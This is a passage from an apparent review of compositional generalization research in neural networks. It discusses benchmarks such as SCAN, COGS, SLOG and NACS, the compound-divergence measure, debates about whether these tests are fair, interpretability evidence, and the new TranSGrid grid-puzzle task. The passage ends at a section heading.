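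It is less clear that the number of kinds is what matters. In artificial phrases such as "the dog a2 a deck", an invented word joins two nouns, just as "on" does in "the dog on a deck". These phrases have their own symbols in the answer, so the network still had to generalize to another structure, but a very similar one. Similarity to the test phrase might explain much of the last step, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the number of kinds.

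Results were weaker on SLOG, a later benchmark with more structural tests in the same format. More varied training data and a simpler notation together raised the average from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on phrases like "on the plate" in subjects rose from nearly zero to about 35%. But accuracy on relative clauses in subjects reached only 1.8% when Moisio and colleagues added more kinds of noun phrase.

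#### Lexical and structural tests in SCAN

SCAN made a more direct comparison possible. Moisio and colleagues built 120 training sets of nearly equal size, varying the diversity of three categories:

- **Verbs.** The held-out verb was "jump", as in the original split.
- **Verb phrases.** The held-out structure was "opposite", which training included only in "walk opposite right". The added structures put the turns and the action in other orders. For example, "walk avaa left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
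- **Whole commands.** New words such as "vp3vp2vp1" took three verb phrases and repeated or reordered them, replacing "twice" and "thrice".

Transformers scored about 0 to 3% in all three categories when there was little diversity and 60 to 90% when there was a lot. Lexical generalization was no easier than structural generalization once both had similar support. Diversity elsewhere in the grammar helped only when the category itself had few members. With ten extra verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase raised the score on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered it from 93% to 76%, probably because the training set had fewer examples of each verb.

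The structural tests in SCAN are closer to lexical tests than the one in COGS is. Each new structure in SCAN has its own signal word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", so a network could treat the structure as a new word with an unusual effect. In COGS, phrases like "on the plate" have three possible signal words, which the network has already seen in phrases modifying objects, and it has to interpret the whole phrase in a new position. The SCAN results are therefore good evidence that diversity matters for both lexical and structural generalization, but weaker evidence that the two are equally hard.

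Moisio and colleagues expect the gap to be negligible for transformers trained on real text, since English has many more kinds of noun phrase than COGS. That is plausible, but they trained only on artificial datasets. They also stress that accuracy usually levelled off below 100%.

### The conflict with compound divergence

The benefit of diversity conflicts with a popular way of measuring how hard a compositional test is. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method along with the database-query benchmark CFQ. The method compares the training and test sets using two numbers between 0 and 1: atom divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of the basic parts differ, and compound divergence, which does the same for combinations of parts.

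Suppose the training set contains "walk twice" and "jump left", and the test set contains "walk left" and "jump twice". Every word is equally common in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. No combination occurs in both, so compound divergence is 1. Keysers and colleagues looked for splits like this one, with low atom divergence and high compound divergence. On CFQ, they found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, and they concluded that compound divergence captures the core difficulty.

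In the SCAN experiments of Moisio and colleagues, accuracy went up with compound divergence. The average correlation was 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for verb phrases and 0.89 for whole commands. This happens because adding "swim" to the training set adds combinations such as "swim twice" that are missing from the test. The two sets become less alike, but the test is no harder and the network has more evidence about how verbs work. Compound divergence can therefore rise because the test is harder or because the training data is more informative, and you can't tell which from the number alone.

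This is a serious problem for compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty. It is less of a problem for the original finding on CFQ, because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence low. Adding verbs also raises atom divergence, so the SCAN variants do not meet the conditions under which Keysers and colleagues recommended the method.

### The fairness dispute

A test may be unfair if a network needs more evidence than the training data contains to pass it. Wu and colleagues raised this possibility about phrases in subject position in COGS. A learner who has seen "the cake on the plate" only as an object might reasonably conclude that such phrases cannot be subjects. Real languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and people presumably learn some of these differences from what they never hear.

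*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) formally defines fair training data. The definition uses a simple learner that is told how the parts of each problem fit together and, during training, is given the correct result of every step. The learner stores each result in a table and looks it up when the same step occurs again. Training data is fair if this learner gets every test problem right.

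Their example is a set of eight logical formulas of the form "if A, then B", where A is true or false, and B is true or false preceded by either "not" or an empty word that changes nothing. Four of the formulas are enough for a fair training set, because together they can show what "not" and the empty word do to each value, and what "if … then" does with each of the four pairs of values. "Not false" and plain "true" both give the value true, so the learner can work out an unseen formula from steps it has already seen.

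A neural network can fail even a fair test, in which the training data determines the answers. Geiger and colleagues built a provably fair task in which a network had to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" implies "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". The networks also learned from the correct results of intermediate steps. Four standard models scored between 47% and 54%, while two models that combined the paired sentences piece by piece scored 80% and 90%. None of the six was a transformer.

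Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) took a stronger position in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks*. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues see a fundamental difference between lexical and structural tests and consider the subject-position test in COGS badly posed. They showed that a lexical test becomes harder if the held-out word no longer resembles others of its class. The structural test becomes easier if training includes some of the missing sentences, and pretrained language models, which have seen the structure elsewhere, have no trouble with it. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that some tests are harder than others.

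Results from a grammar-based system give some support to Jabbar and colleagues. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports that the system got every lexical item in COGS right and also handled deeper nesting. It scored 0% on phrases like "the cake on the table" in subject position, because the training data has such phrases only to the right of the verb and the system had learned no operation for the left. The system composes meanings by rule, so this score cannot show that it is generally unable to compose.

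Moisio and colleagues also object to the definition itself. Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness but later call it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary. If it were necessary, it would exclude all three structural tests in COGS and, read literally, SCAN's "jump" test too, since a lookup table with no entry for "twice" applied to JUMP cannot answer "jump twice". Moisio and colleagues read the condition more loosely and count a new word as fair if it has the same logical form as familiar ones. On either reading, it is strange to judge what other learners can infer by the standard of a learner that only looks things up.

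Their main argument is that people can handle such cases. For example, readers can understand a sentence whose subject is a long clause about a hedgehog, a cake and a burrow, even if they have never seen that exact structure as a subject. But those readers have seen many other kinds of subjects, so the example does not show what people would do with training as narrow as COGS provides.

Kim and Smolensky (2024) tested this more directly in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*. English-speaking adults learned a small invented language by describing short videos of shapes hitting one another. Sentences began with the verb, and an adjective could follow a noun, but in training adjectives followed only objects. The adults then had to describe scenes where the subject needed an adjective.

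In one experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Of 68 people, 26 learned the language well enough to describe all the repeated training scenes correctly, and they gave the expected answer for 88% of the new scenes. They may have relied on English, where "blue" can also describe a subject. In a second experiment, the adjective meant that a shape had cracked in the collision. In English, an adjective after the object can express a result like this for the object, as in "wiped the table clean", but not for the subject. Of 112 people, 55 learned the language successfully, and they still gave the expected answer 68% of the time.

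People tend to extend a modifier to new positions, even when the training examples leave the question open. But they may have carried over a more general lesson from English, that most things you can say about an object can also be said about a subject. A network trained only on COGS lacks that wider exposure to English. The study that found this tendency also used adjectives rather than phrases like "on the plate", and it counted only participants who had mastered the training examples.

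Kim and Smolensky accept that the training data in COGS allows more than one conclusion, but they regard this as the purpose of the test. If the data allowed only one, the test could not show which conclusion a learner tends to draw. On this view, a score of zero is informative even if the test is unfair by Geiger's definition, because it shows that the network generalizes differently from most people. But it does not follow that the network cannot combine parts, since a network that had wrongly learned that certain phrases can only be objects would get the same score.

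## When a high score shows less than composition

A network can also pass a SCAN test without combining parts in any interesting way. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues removed a connection that translation models normally rely on, and the network's scores on SCAN often stayed the same or went up.

### A decoder that cannot see its own output

At each step, the decoder normally receives the action it has just produced. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues removed this input in recurrent networks with attention. The decoder kept its internal state and could still attend to any word of the command. It got every command right on SCAN's random split. The table gives the average of three runs on the add-primitive splits for three common kinds of recurrent unit.

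| Recurrent unit | "Turn left", full | "Turn left", reduced | "Jump", full | "Jump", reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 81.1% | 92.0% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| GRU | 59.1% | 90.8% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| LSTM | 83.8% | 57.6% | 9.7% | 0.8% |

With a reduced decoder, the GRU network gained more than 30 points on "turn left", but the LSTM network lost 26. Scores for both full networks varied by about 17 points between runs, so the table doesn't show that a reduced decoder is better in general. The reduced decoder didn't help on "jump" until training included some longer "jump" commands. With eight of them, the reduced GRU network scored 99.0% and the full one 88.0%.

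The reduced decoder can succeed because SCAN allows a simple strategy. To translate "jump opposite left after walk twice", a network can attend to "walk" and output WALK twice, move to "opposite left" and output LTURN twice, then attend to "jump" and output JUMP. It has to count and keep its place in the command, but it never needs to refer to its earlier output. No phrase takes more than 24 actions, and "after" changes the order only once per command.

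Bastings and colleagues suspected that a decoder with access to its own output might learn false patterns from it. SCAN's "turn left" split may be an example. In the longer training commands, a single LTURN always comes just before WALK, LOOK, RUN or JUMP. A network that has learned this pattern will have trouble with "turn left and turn right", whose correct output is LTURN RTURN.

Pointing, counting and copying could be called a kind of composition. SCAN's own rules do little more than copy, repeat and reorder blocks of actions, so a network that uses this strategy on new commands has arguably learned what there is to learn from SCAN. In that case, a perfect score shows only that the network can do this simple kind of composition.

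### NACS: from actions back to commands

Bastings and colleagues proposed a harder test, NACS, which is SCAN in reverse. The network receives a list of actions and has to write a command that would produce them. A program then translates the command back into actions, and any command that reproduces the original list counts as correct.

By SCAN's rules, 14 commands produce the action sequence LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN, including "turn around left", "turn opposite left twice" and "turn left and turn left thrice". In SCAN, each of these commands maps to only one action sequence. In NACS, the network is given the actions and has to produce one of the 14 commands. After writing "turn around left", it must stop, but after writing "turn opposite left", it must continue, for example with "twice". The actions are the same in both cases, so the next word depends on the words the network has already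 written.

The reduced decoder doesn't receive those words. In training it sees different commands as the correct answer for the same four actions, and it can easily start one command and finish another. "Turn opposite left" with nothing after it gives only two turns. The joining words cause the same problem. "Walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both give WALK JUMP, so the choice between "and" and "after" depends on which verb came first.

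| Split | SCAN, full GRU | NACS, full GRU | NACS, reduced GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 100% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| "Turn left" | 59.1% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| "Jump" | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the random split, SCAN doesn't distinguish the full network from the reduced one, but NACS separates them by almost 50 points. NACS is also harder for the full network when "jump" is new. Adding 32 longer "jump" commands to training raised the network's score to 99.6% on SCAN but only 42.0% on NACS.

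NACS is an early example of a test that gives the target without stating the solution, but the search is small. A command has at most two phrases, so the network only has to find where to divide the actions and which phrase describes each part. The parts also interact as little as they do in SCAN, since each phrase always stands for the same block of actions.

The missing connection mattered somewhat in real translation too. Between English and French, the reduced GRU network scored about two points lower on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Bastings and colleagues also repeated Lake and Baroni's experiment with the invented word "daxy". Their full GRU network had attention, and they stopped training when the score on separate validation data was best. Over three runs, it translated 17 of 24 new English sentences correctly, whereas Lake and Baroni's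 network got one of eight right. The original failure therefore came partly from how Lake and Baroni built and trained their network.

### Solving the word splits by simple means

By 2021, a fairly ordinary recurrent network could solve every SCAN split that holds back a word or a combination of words. Auersperger and Pecina (2021), in *Solving SCAN Tasks with Data Augmentation and Input Embeddings*, averaged between 98.9% and 99.99% on the six splits of this kind, with 25 runs on each. They made three changes:

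- **Extra words.** For the "jump" split they added 75 made-up verbs to training, and for the others 75 made-up directions. "Walk around dir3" becomes DIR3 WALK four times over.
- **Direct access to words.** Attention normally gives the decoder a weighted average of the encoder's states, which mix each word with its neighbours. Here the decoder received an average of the word embeddings themselves, so "jump" looked the same to it in every command.
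- **Noise.** They added random noise to the embeddings during training.

Most of the improvement came from the extra words. With 100 made-up directions and no other change, an ordinary recurrent network went from 0% to 98.7% on "around right". On "jump", 100 made-up verbs raised its score from 0.1% to only 57.9%, and it needed the other changes as well. Patel and colleagues later solved the "jump" split by adding verbs alone, which fits these results.

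Auersperger and Pecina doubted that their own network was using much composition. They describe its likely method as "align and translate", which means finding the right word in the command and writing the one action that matches it. "Jump" matches JUMP and "right" matches RTURN. A network that has learned the pattern for "around" with dozens of directions only has to put RTURN where the direction goes.

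They therefore proposed a split in which neither of the words to be combined has an action of its own. It holds back from training the 3,890 commands SCAN's grammar generates that contain "around left twice" or "around right twice". Training still includes "jump around left", "jump around left thrice" and "jump twice". On the test commands, an ordinary network scored 10.1%, their improved network 8.8%, and the improved network with 100 extra directions 5.5%.

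Length probably doesn't explain these failures. "Jump around left twice" needs 16 actions, and training includes "jump around left thrice", which needs 24. SCAN's length split also leaves a combination of "around" with a repeating word out of training, and networks tested on that split failed on most commands that contained it. The new split shows that such a combination can be hard even when its answer is shorter than others in training.

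It is less clear that the new split tests a deeper kind of composition, as Auersperger and Pecina suggest it does. SCAN has only two repeating words, "twice" and "thrice", so a network has little evidence that they are interchangeable. Moisio and colleagues found that transformers did much better on new structures when training included many structures of the same kind. More repeating words might help for the same reason, though Auersperger and Pecina point out that phrases like "thirty-seven times" would soon make the answers unmanageably long.

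### Do compositional benchmarks agree?

If SCAN, COGS and similar benchmarks measured one ability, a model that beat another on one of them should usually beat it on the rest. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, using six models on 18 splits of four datasets. SCAN and COGS are generated from rules. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, contain human-written questions that the model has to turn into database queries.

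Of the six models, T5 and BART were pretrained on large amounts of text, two recurrent networks and a transformer were trained from scratch, and one had a built-in parser designed for compositional tasks. Their rankings shifted a good deal across datasets and splits. BART scored 78.6% on COGS's new combinations but 0.4% on SCAN's "jump" split, where T5 scored 95.0%. On SCAN's length split, T5 scored slightly below a recurrent network trained from scratch. The model with the parser was competitive on GeoQuery but scored only 12.3% on SCAN's random split.

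Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Six models make 15 pairs, so without ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 15

The value is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Splits compared | Average τ |
| --- | --- |
| A split with itself, in different training runs | 0.76 |
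| Two splits of data written by people | 0.54 |
| The same dataset, split in different ways | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, split in the same way | 0.32 |
| Two splits of rule-generated data | 0.22 |
| One written by people, one rule-generated | 0.19 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |
| All pairs of splits | 0.22 |

An average of 0.22 means that two splits rank about nine of the 15 pairs of models in the same order, compared with seven or eight by chance. Only ten of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. The low figure for length splits is especially hard to reconcile with treating productivity as a single ability, because these tests all require the same thing.

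Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Five of the six models scored 0.4% or less on "jump", so their order on that split means very little, even though Sun and colleagues found no link between how hard two splits were and how well their rankings agreed. Six models is also a small sample. Still, rankings from the same split agreed far better than rankings from different splits, and noise within a split cannot explain that gap.

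Agreement between two splits doesn't prove that they test a shared compositional ability. Several of the highest agreement values were between a compositional split and a random one, such as 0.84 between one of Spider's harder splits and GeoQuery's random split. Models that are good at writing database queries may do well on both.

The choice of words also affected scores. When Sun and colleagues replaced some words with meaningless strings, the scores of the pretrained models T5 and BART fell sharply, while those of the models trained from scratch did not. Part of the pretrained models' advantage on these tests seems to come from already knowing the words. On SCAN's "turn left" split, the agreement between model rankings before and after the replacement was only 0.29 for one kind of string and 0.23 for another, although the grammar was the same.

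### From SCAN to translation

An artificial benchmark can still point towards better models. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested this by improving a transformer on SCAN and then using the same design for translation. They added a gate that controls how much each attention layer contributes and a learned preference for symbols at certain distances. Both ideas came from convolutional networks, which had done well on "jump".

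| Test | Ordinary transformer | Modified transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN "jump" | 3.4% | 43.0% |
| SCAN "around right" | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| German to English (BLEU) | 34.64 | 34.66 |
| Nepali to English (BLEU) | 7.94 | 8.40 |
| English to Nepali (BLEU) | 4.43 | 5.01 |

The score on "jump" rose more than twelvefold, but the score on German–English translation, which has plenty of training data, didn't change. On the much smaller Nepali and Sinhala datasets, the modified transformer scored 3.6% to 13.1% higher than the ordinary one. These gains are small in absolute terms, since the 13.1% is a rise from 4.43 to 5.01.

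Chaabouni and colleagues also built a version of the "jump" test from real text. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, as in *nouvelle réponse* ("new response") and *réponse spécifique* ("specific response"). They filtered a large collection of English–French sentences so that each of eight nouns appeared in training with only one adjective; "response", for example, appeared only with "specific". In the 659 test sentences, these nouns appeared with adjectives that go on the other side of the noun in French.

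The ordinary transformer often dropped the adjective or replaced it with one that fit the familiar word order. For example, it translated "good solution" as *solution adéquate* instead of *bonne solution*. The modified transformer produced both the expected noun and adjective 14% more often, in relative terms. This measure also penalizes good synonyms in the right place, so it is only a rough guide to composition.

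These results give some support to SCAN as a predictor of gains in translation, but not much. Chaabouni and colleagues tried four modifications that raised the "jump" score. One of them, which replaced attention with convolutions, raised it to 25.7% but made German–English translation 3% worse. Only the version in the table improved Nepali and Sinhala translation in every direction, and they had to check ordinary translation first to find the design worth keeping.

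### What more behaviour can show

Vegner and colleagues conclude more broadly from cases like these that a high score is evidence of systematic representations only if the test requires them, and that it is difficult to be sure no shortcut exists. They compare this to a well-known task in animal psychology, in which an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different", until later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied a set of items was.

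A similar example is a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the street map implied by its answers had roads that don't exist. When researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

One response is to test more behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the most systematic of Lake and Baroni's meta-learning networks, which had got every test command right in the coloured-circle task. They kept the 14 examples, generated 100 new commands from the same grammar, and tried each command with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the commands, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

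Suppose "dax" means RED and "zup", which appears only on its own in the examples, means YELLOW. The network succeeded on commands like "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". But when the first word was "dax", which makes the intended answer YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED, it answered correctly in only 46% of assignments. Its success also depended on the colour of the new word, ranging from 62% for green to 16% for yellow, whereas a learner with the rules would treat all the colours alike.

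The network also had trouble with new functions. In training, functions had produced two to eight circles, and the network could not learn one that repeated a colour nine times. A new network that Goodale and Mascarenhas trained without any functions of length four could not reliably learn those either. Nobody has given these commands to people, so we don't know how humans would compare. But the perfect score on the original test was clearly a poor guide to how the network would handle slightly different commands.

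### When behaviour implies representation

The best reply to Vegner and colleagues is that a demanding enough test does reveal something about representations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks that turn each image into a list of numbers, *z*.

Suppose that images vary in three ways: cat or dog, indoors or outdoors, day or night. That makes eight combinations. A simple linear classifier learns to read all three features from *z*, but it trains on only four combinations: one starting point, such as a cat indoors by day, and the three that differ from it in one feature. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh require the classifier to get all eight combinations right. They also require it to give the same probabilities whichever starting point it trained from. If it can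 do both, then *z* must have the form:

*z* = *u*₁(animal) + *u*₂(place) + *u*₃(time)

Each feature adds its own part to *z*, with no interaction term. Changing one feature must also move *z* at a right angle to the change caused by any other. The proof assumes a linear classifier and a standard training method.

This answers the claim that behaviour can never establish representations, but the test is much stricter than an ordinary benchmark. The classifier must succeed when trained on any permitted training set, with matching probabilities each time, and a single score on SCAN's "jump" split can't show that. Uselis and colleagues found that real vision models had the predicted structure only partly. Models with more of it did better on unseen combinations, which is at least consistent with the theory.

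The result also leaves out arrangement. A sum of parts can record that an image contains a cat and a person, but not which is on top of the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example depends on this kind of difference, since "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same words in a different order.

### Looking inside the networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for representations that do record arrangement. They used an idea from the 1980s debate, in which each word has a vector *f* (a list of numbers) and each position in the sentence has a vector *r*. The representation of "cats chase dogs" is then:

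*E* = *W*(*f*_cats ⊗ *r*_subject + *f*_chase ⊗ *r*_verb + *f*_dogs ⊗ *r*_object) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which ties the word to its position. *W* stretches and rotates the result, and *b* shifts it. Swapping "cats" and "dogs" now gives a different *E*, even though it is built from the same three word vectors and three position vectors.

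The method has three steps:

1. Take a trained network and record its internal representations of many inputs.
2. Fit the equation so that its output is as close as possible to those representations.
3. Put the equation's output into the network in place of the original representation, and see whether the network still behaves in the same way.

Behaviour changed little or not at all, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. Edits to the representation also had the expected effects. When McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" to the object's position in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The equation worked for "scientist" as a subject even when they had fitted it without any such sentence.

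This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that networks store each sentence as an unanalysed whole. If a network has separate vectors for "John", "Mary", subject and object, it has what it needs to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas could still reply that the architecture doesn't guarantee this structure. Many networks have failed on SCAN, and McCoy and colleagues' small networks had already mastered their tasks when they were analysed.

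A system that has parts won't necessarily recombine them, even if it is a classical computer. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a machine that builds sentences from symbols for "John", "Mary" and "loves". Its sentences are compositional, but a programmer could still make it accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that such a machine is possible but point out that it needs an extra rule to block the second sentence.

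Researchers can also easily find a representation that a network doesn't use. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, measured how often this leads to mistakes. They assembled 41 cases in which they already knew whether a representation affected the output, and in 34 it did not. Treating a representation as used whenever it was readable gave the wrong verdict in 13 of the 34. Changing the representation and watching the output, without further checks, gave seven wrong verdicts. Their full procedure also compares each change with control changes and checks that the altered state is realistic. It gave one such wrong verdict and correctly identified all seven representations that the network did use.

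Cao and Wang then examined small T5 models they had trained to turn sentences into logical forms. The training data included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but no sentences with both. The models got every test sentence right, including those that combined the two. Swapping the internal signal that represents who did what to whom changed the output much more than the control swaps did, so the models had apparently succeeded by using that signal. On sentences from SLOG, the structural benchmark related to COGS, the same procedure supported this conclusion for two of three training runs and was inconclusive for the other.

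The link between representations and scores is weaker in SCAN-like data. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice then look", with varying numbers of meaningless words mixed in. They measured how well a simple function could predict the representation of "jump twice" from those of its parts. The prediction error accounted for 73% of the variation in average test accuracy across noise levels, but that accuracy ranged only from about 42% to 47%. Training the transformers to reduce the error improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

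The measure is flawed, however, because in the training method An and Du define the representation of "jump twice" as the average of those for "jump" and "twice". A function that averages its two inputs would therefore predict it perfectly in any network, systematic or not. The test commands also had 5 to 12 verbs, compared with at most two in the noisy training data, so the accuracy they were trying to predict depended largely on length.

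## TranSGrid: a task with interacting actions and no stated solution

Qi and colleagues introduced TranSGrid in September 2026. A network is given a start board and a target board and has to output a list of actions that turns the first into the second. Like NACS, the reversed version of SCAN, TranSGrid doesn't include the solution in the input, but the search is much larger and the actions interact.

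TranSGrid is short for "transformation on a grid". Qi and colleagues wanted clearly defined basic actions that interact a lot, and a program that could generate items and recognize any correct answer. Most existing tasks lack at least one of these. Programming has no agreed set of basic actions, and devising spreadsheet-editing problems where the actions interact takes a lot of human work. In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules, a network may fail simply because it misread a cluttered picture.

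### Boards and moves

Each board has six rows and six columns, with a digit from 0 to 9 in every cell. There are ten types of action:

| Action types | Effect | Distinct moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROW_LEFT, ROW_RIGHT | shift a row one place; the digit that drops off the end comes back on the other side | 12 |
| COL_UP, COL_DOWN | shift a column in the same way | 12 |
| ROW_UP, ROW_DOWN | swap a row with the one above or below | 6 |
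| COL_LEFT, COL_RIGHT | swap a column with the one beside it | 6 |
| BLOCK_CW, BLOCK_CCW | rotate a 2×2 block a quarter turn, clockwise or counterclockwise | 50 |

An action also needs a place. Eight of the types apply to any of six rows or columns, and the other two apply to any of 25 blocks, so there are 8 × 6 + 2 × 25 = 98 possible instructions. However, moving row 3 up has the same effect as moving row 2 down. There are 12 such pairs, which leaves 86 distinct moves. (The count only works if the top and bottom rows are neighbours, and likewise the outermost columns.)

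To make an item, a program fills a start board with random digits, chooses a list of moves and runs them to get the target board. This list, called the reference sequence, guarantees that the item has a solution, but there may be others, including shorter ones.

Formally, let *B*₀ be the start board, *G* the target board and *T*(*a*, *B*) the board that results from making move *a* on board *B*. A sequence of moves *a*₁, …, *a*_L produces a series of boards:

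*B*ₜ = *T*(*a*ₜ, *B*ₜ₋₁) for *t* = 1, …, *L*

The sequence solves the item if *B*_L = *G*. A grader checks this by running the moves.

Moves only rearrange digits, so a later move can hide what an earlier one did but, unlike "remove_first" in PCFG SET, can't destroy it. Repeated digits make the changes harder to trace. With ten digits in 36 cells, each digit appears 3.6 times on average, so a solver who finds a 7 in a new place often can't tell which 7 it is.

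The tile board described earlier had 16 possible two-move sequences. TranSGrid has 86² = 7,396, as well as 636,056 sequences of three moves and about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ of nine.

### Three moves that change four cells

Suppose the top left corner of a board has 1 2 3 in one row and 5 6 7 in the row below. Three rotations of overlapping blocks give:

1. Left block clockwise: 1 2 3 / 5 6 7 → 5 1 3 / 6 2 7
2. Right block clockwise: 5 1 3 / 6 2 7 → 5 2 1 / 6 7 3
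3. Left block counterclockwise: 5 2 1 / 6 7 3 → 2 7 1 / 5 6 3

The last move reverses the first, so it puts the 5 and the 6 back where they started, but not the 1 and the 2, because the second move has shifted those. People who solve the Rubik's Cube use the same trick of making a move, doing something else and then reversing the first move.

A single rotation changes four cells that form a square. After all three rotations, the final board also differs from the first in only four cells, but these are the three cells of the top row and the one at the right end of the bottom row. No single move affects just those four. A solver who sees only the two boards has to work out that three overlapping rotations would produce this pattern.

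Moves can also cancel over a much larger area. Suppose a solver shifts the top row left, swaps the first two columns, shifts the top row right, and swaps the first two columns again. In the other five rows, the two swaps cancel. In the top row, they act on different pairs of digits, so 1 2 3 4 5 6 becomes 3 1 2 4 5 6, and only these first three cells of the board end up changed.

Qi and colleagues collected 12 combinations of this kind. Each has three to five moves and rearranges two to five cells. One uses five rotations just to swap a digit with the one below it.

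### Deduction, induction and abduction

Qi and colleagues divide the difficulty of the task into three kinds of reasoning, which go back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* is an urn of balls and three statements about it:

- Rule: all the balls in this urn are red.
- Case: all the balls in this sample come from this urn.
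- Result: all the balls in this sample are red.

Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, and the result must be true if they are. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result, and it can be wrong because the urn may contain white balls that nobody drew. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result, and it can be wrong because the red balls may come from a different urn.

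In TranSGrid, the rules describe what moves do, a case is a list of moves on a particular board, and the result is the final board. The definitions that Qi and colleagues use fit this scheme fairly well:

- Deduction is working out the next board from the current board and a move.
- Induction is discovering from examples how moves combine, cancel or hide one another, and applying this to new boards.
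- Abduction is inferring, from the start and target boards, a list of moves that would produce the target.

A network starts with no information about what any move does, so it also needs induction to learn the ten basic actions. Qi and colleagues use "induction" only for the combinations.

These terms are not standard. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI researchers have no agreed definition of abduction. Some mean by it choosing the best of several explanations, and others mean coming up with one. Salimi and colleagues trace the confusion to Peirce, who described abduction in both ways. In his best-known version, if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true.

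The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's pattern of abduction produces no new ideas, because anyone who uses it must already have the hypothesis in mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Peirce on Abduction*). The objection applies to TranSGrid, where the hard part is thinking of a list of moves, since running the list shows for certain whether it works. Any list that works is acceptable, so the solver doesn't have to find out which moves the program actually made, and the task could equally well be called planning.

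In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the same three terms differently. They trained language models on programming problems the models generated themselves. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to supply whichever is missing. Finding the output is deduction, finding an input is abduction, and finding the program from examples of inputs and outputs is induction. If the start board is the input and the list of moves is the program, then TranSGrid asks for the program, which Zhao and colleagues would call induction. The match isn't exact, because they also test each program on hidden inputs, whereas a TranSGrid solution only has to work on one board. The choice of label doesn't affect any of the scores, but it matters when comparing claims about "abduction" across papers.

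### Measuring the three demands

Qi and colleagues measure each kind of reasoning with a number based on the reference sequence. For deduction they use its length *L*, since each extra move means working out one more board. For induction they use *K*, which is how many of the 12 combinations the program deliberately put into the sequence.

For abduction they use a concealment score, which is high when many moves leave little visible change. The calculation starts with *D*, the number of cells that differ between the two boards, and converts it to an effective length *L*_eff, the number of random moves that would typically change that many cells. To find out what is typical, Qi and colleagues ran 400 random sequences of each length:

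| Random moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of cells changed | 7.2 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 | 27.8 |

Values between those for consecutive lengths come from drawing straight lines, including one from zero cells at zero moves. The score is then:

*H* = *L* − *L*_eff

*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*H* − 6)/2))

*H* is roughly the number of moves that the visible change doesn't account for. The second formula converts *H* to a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at *H* = 6, half the longest reference length. Qi and colleagues then divide the scores into five equal levels, from 0–0.2 (level 1) to 0.8–1 (level 5).

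As an example, take the three rotations above and carry them out three times in the same place. The result is 3 1 7 / 5 6 2, so nine moves have changed four cells:

- *L*_eff = 4/7.2 ≈ 0.56
- *H* ≈ 9 − 0.56 = 8.44
- *A* ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−1.22)) ≈ 0.77, which is level 4

Nine moves that change about 26 cells, as random ones usually do, score only 0.05.

The same example shows that *L* can overstate how many moves an item requires. Rotating the left block clockwise, then the right block counterclockwise, then the left block counterclockwise gives the same board in three moves.

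The score also depends heavily on length. A sequence needs at least four moves to reach level 2, and at least ten to reach level 5 unless the target is the same as the start.

### Training and test items

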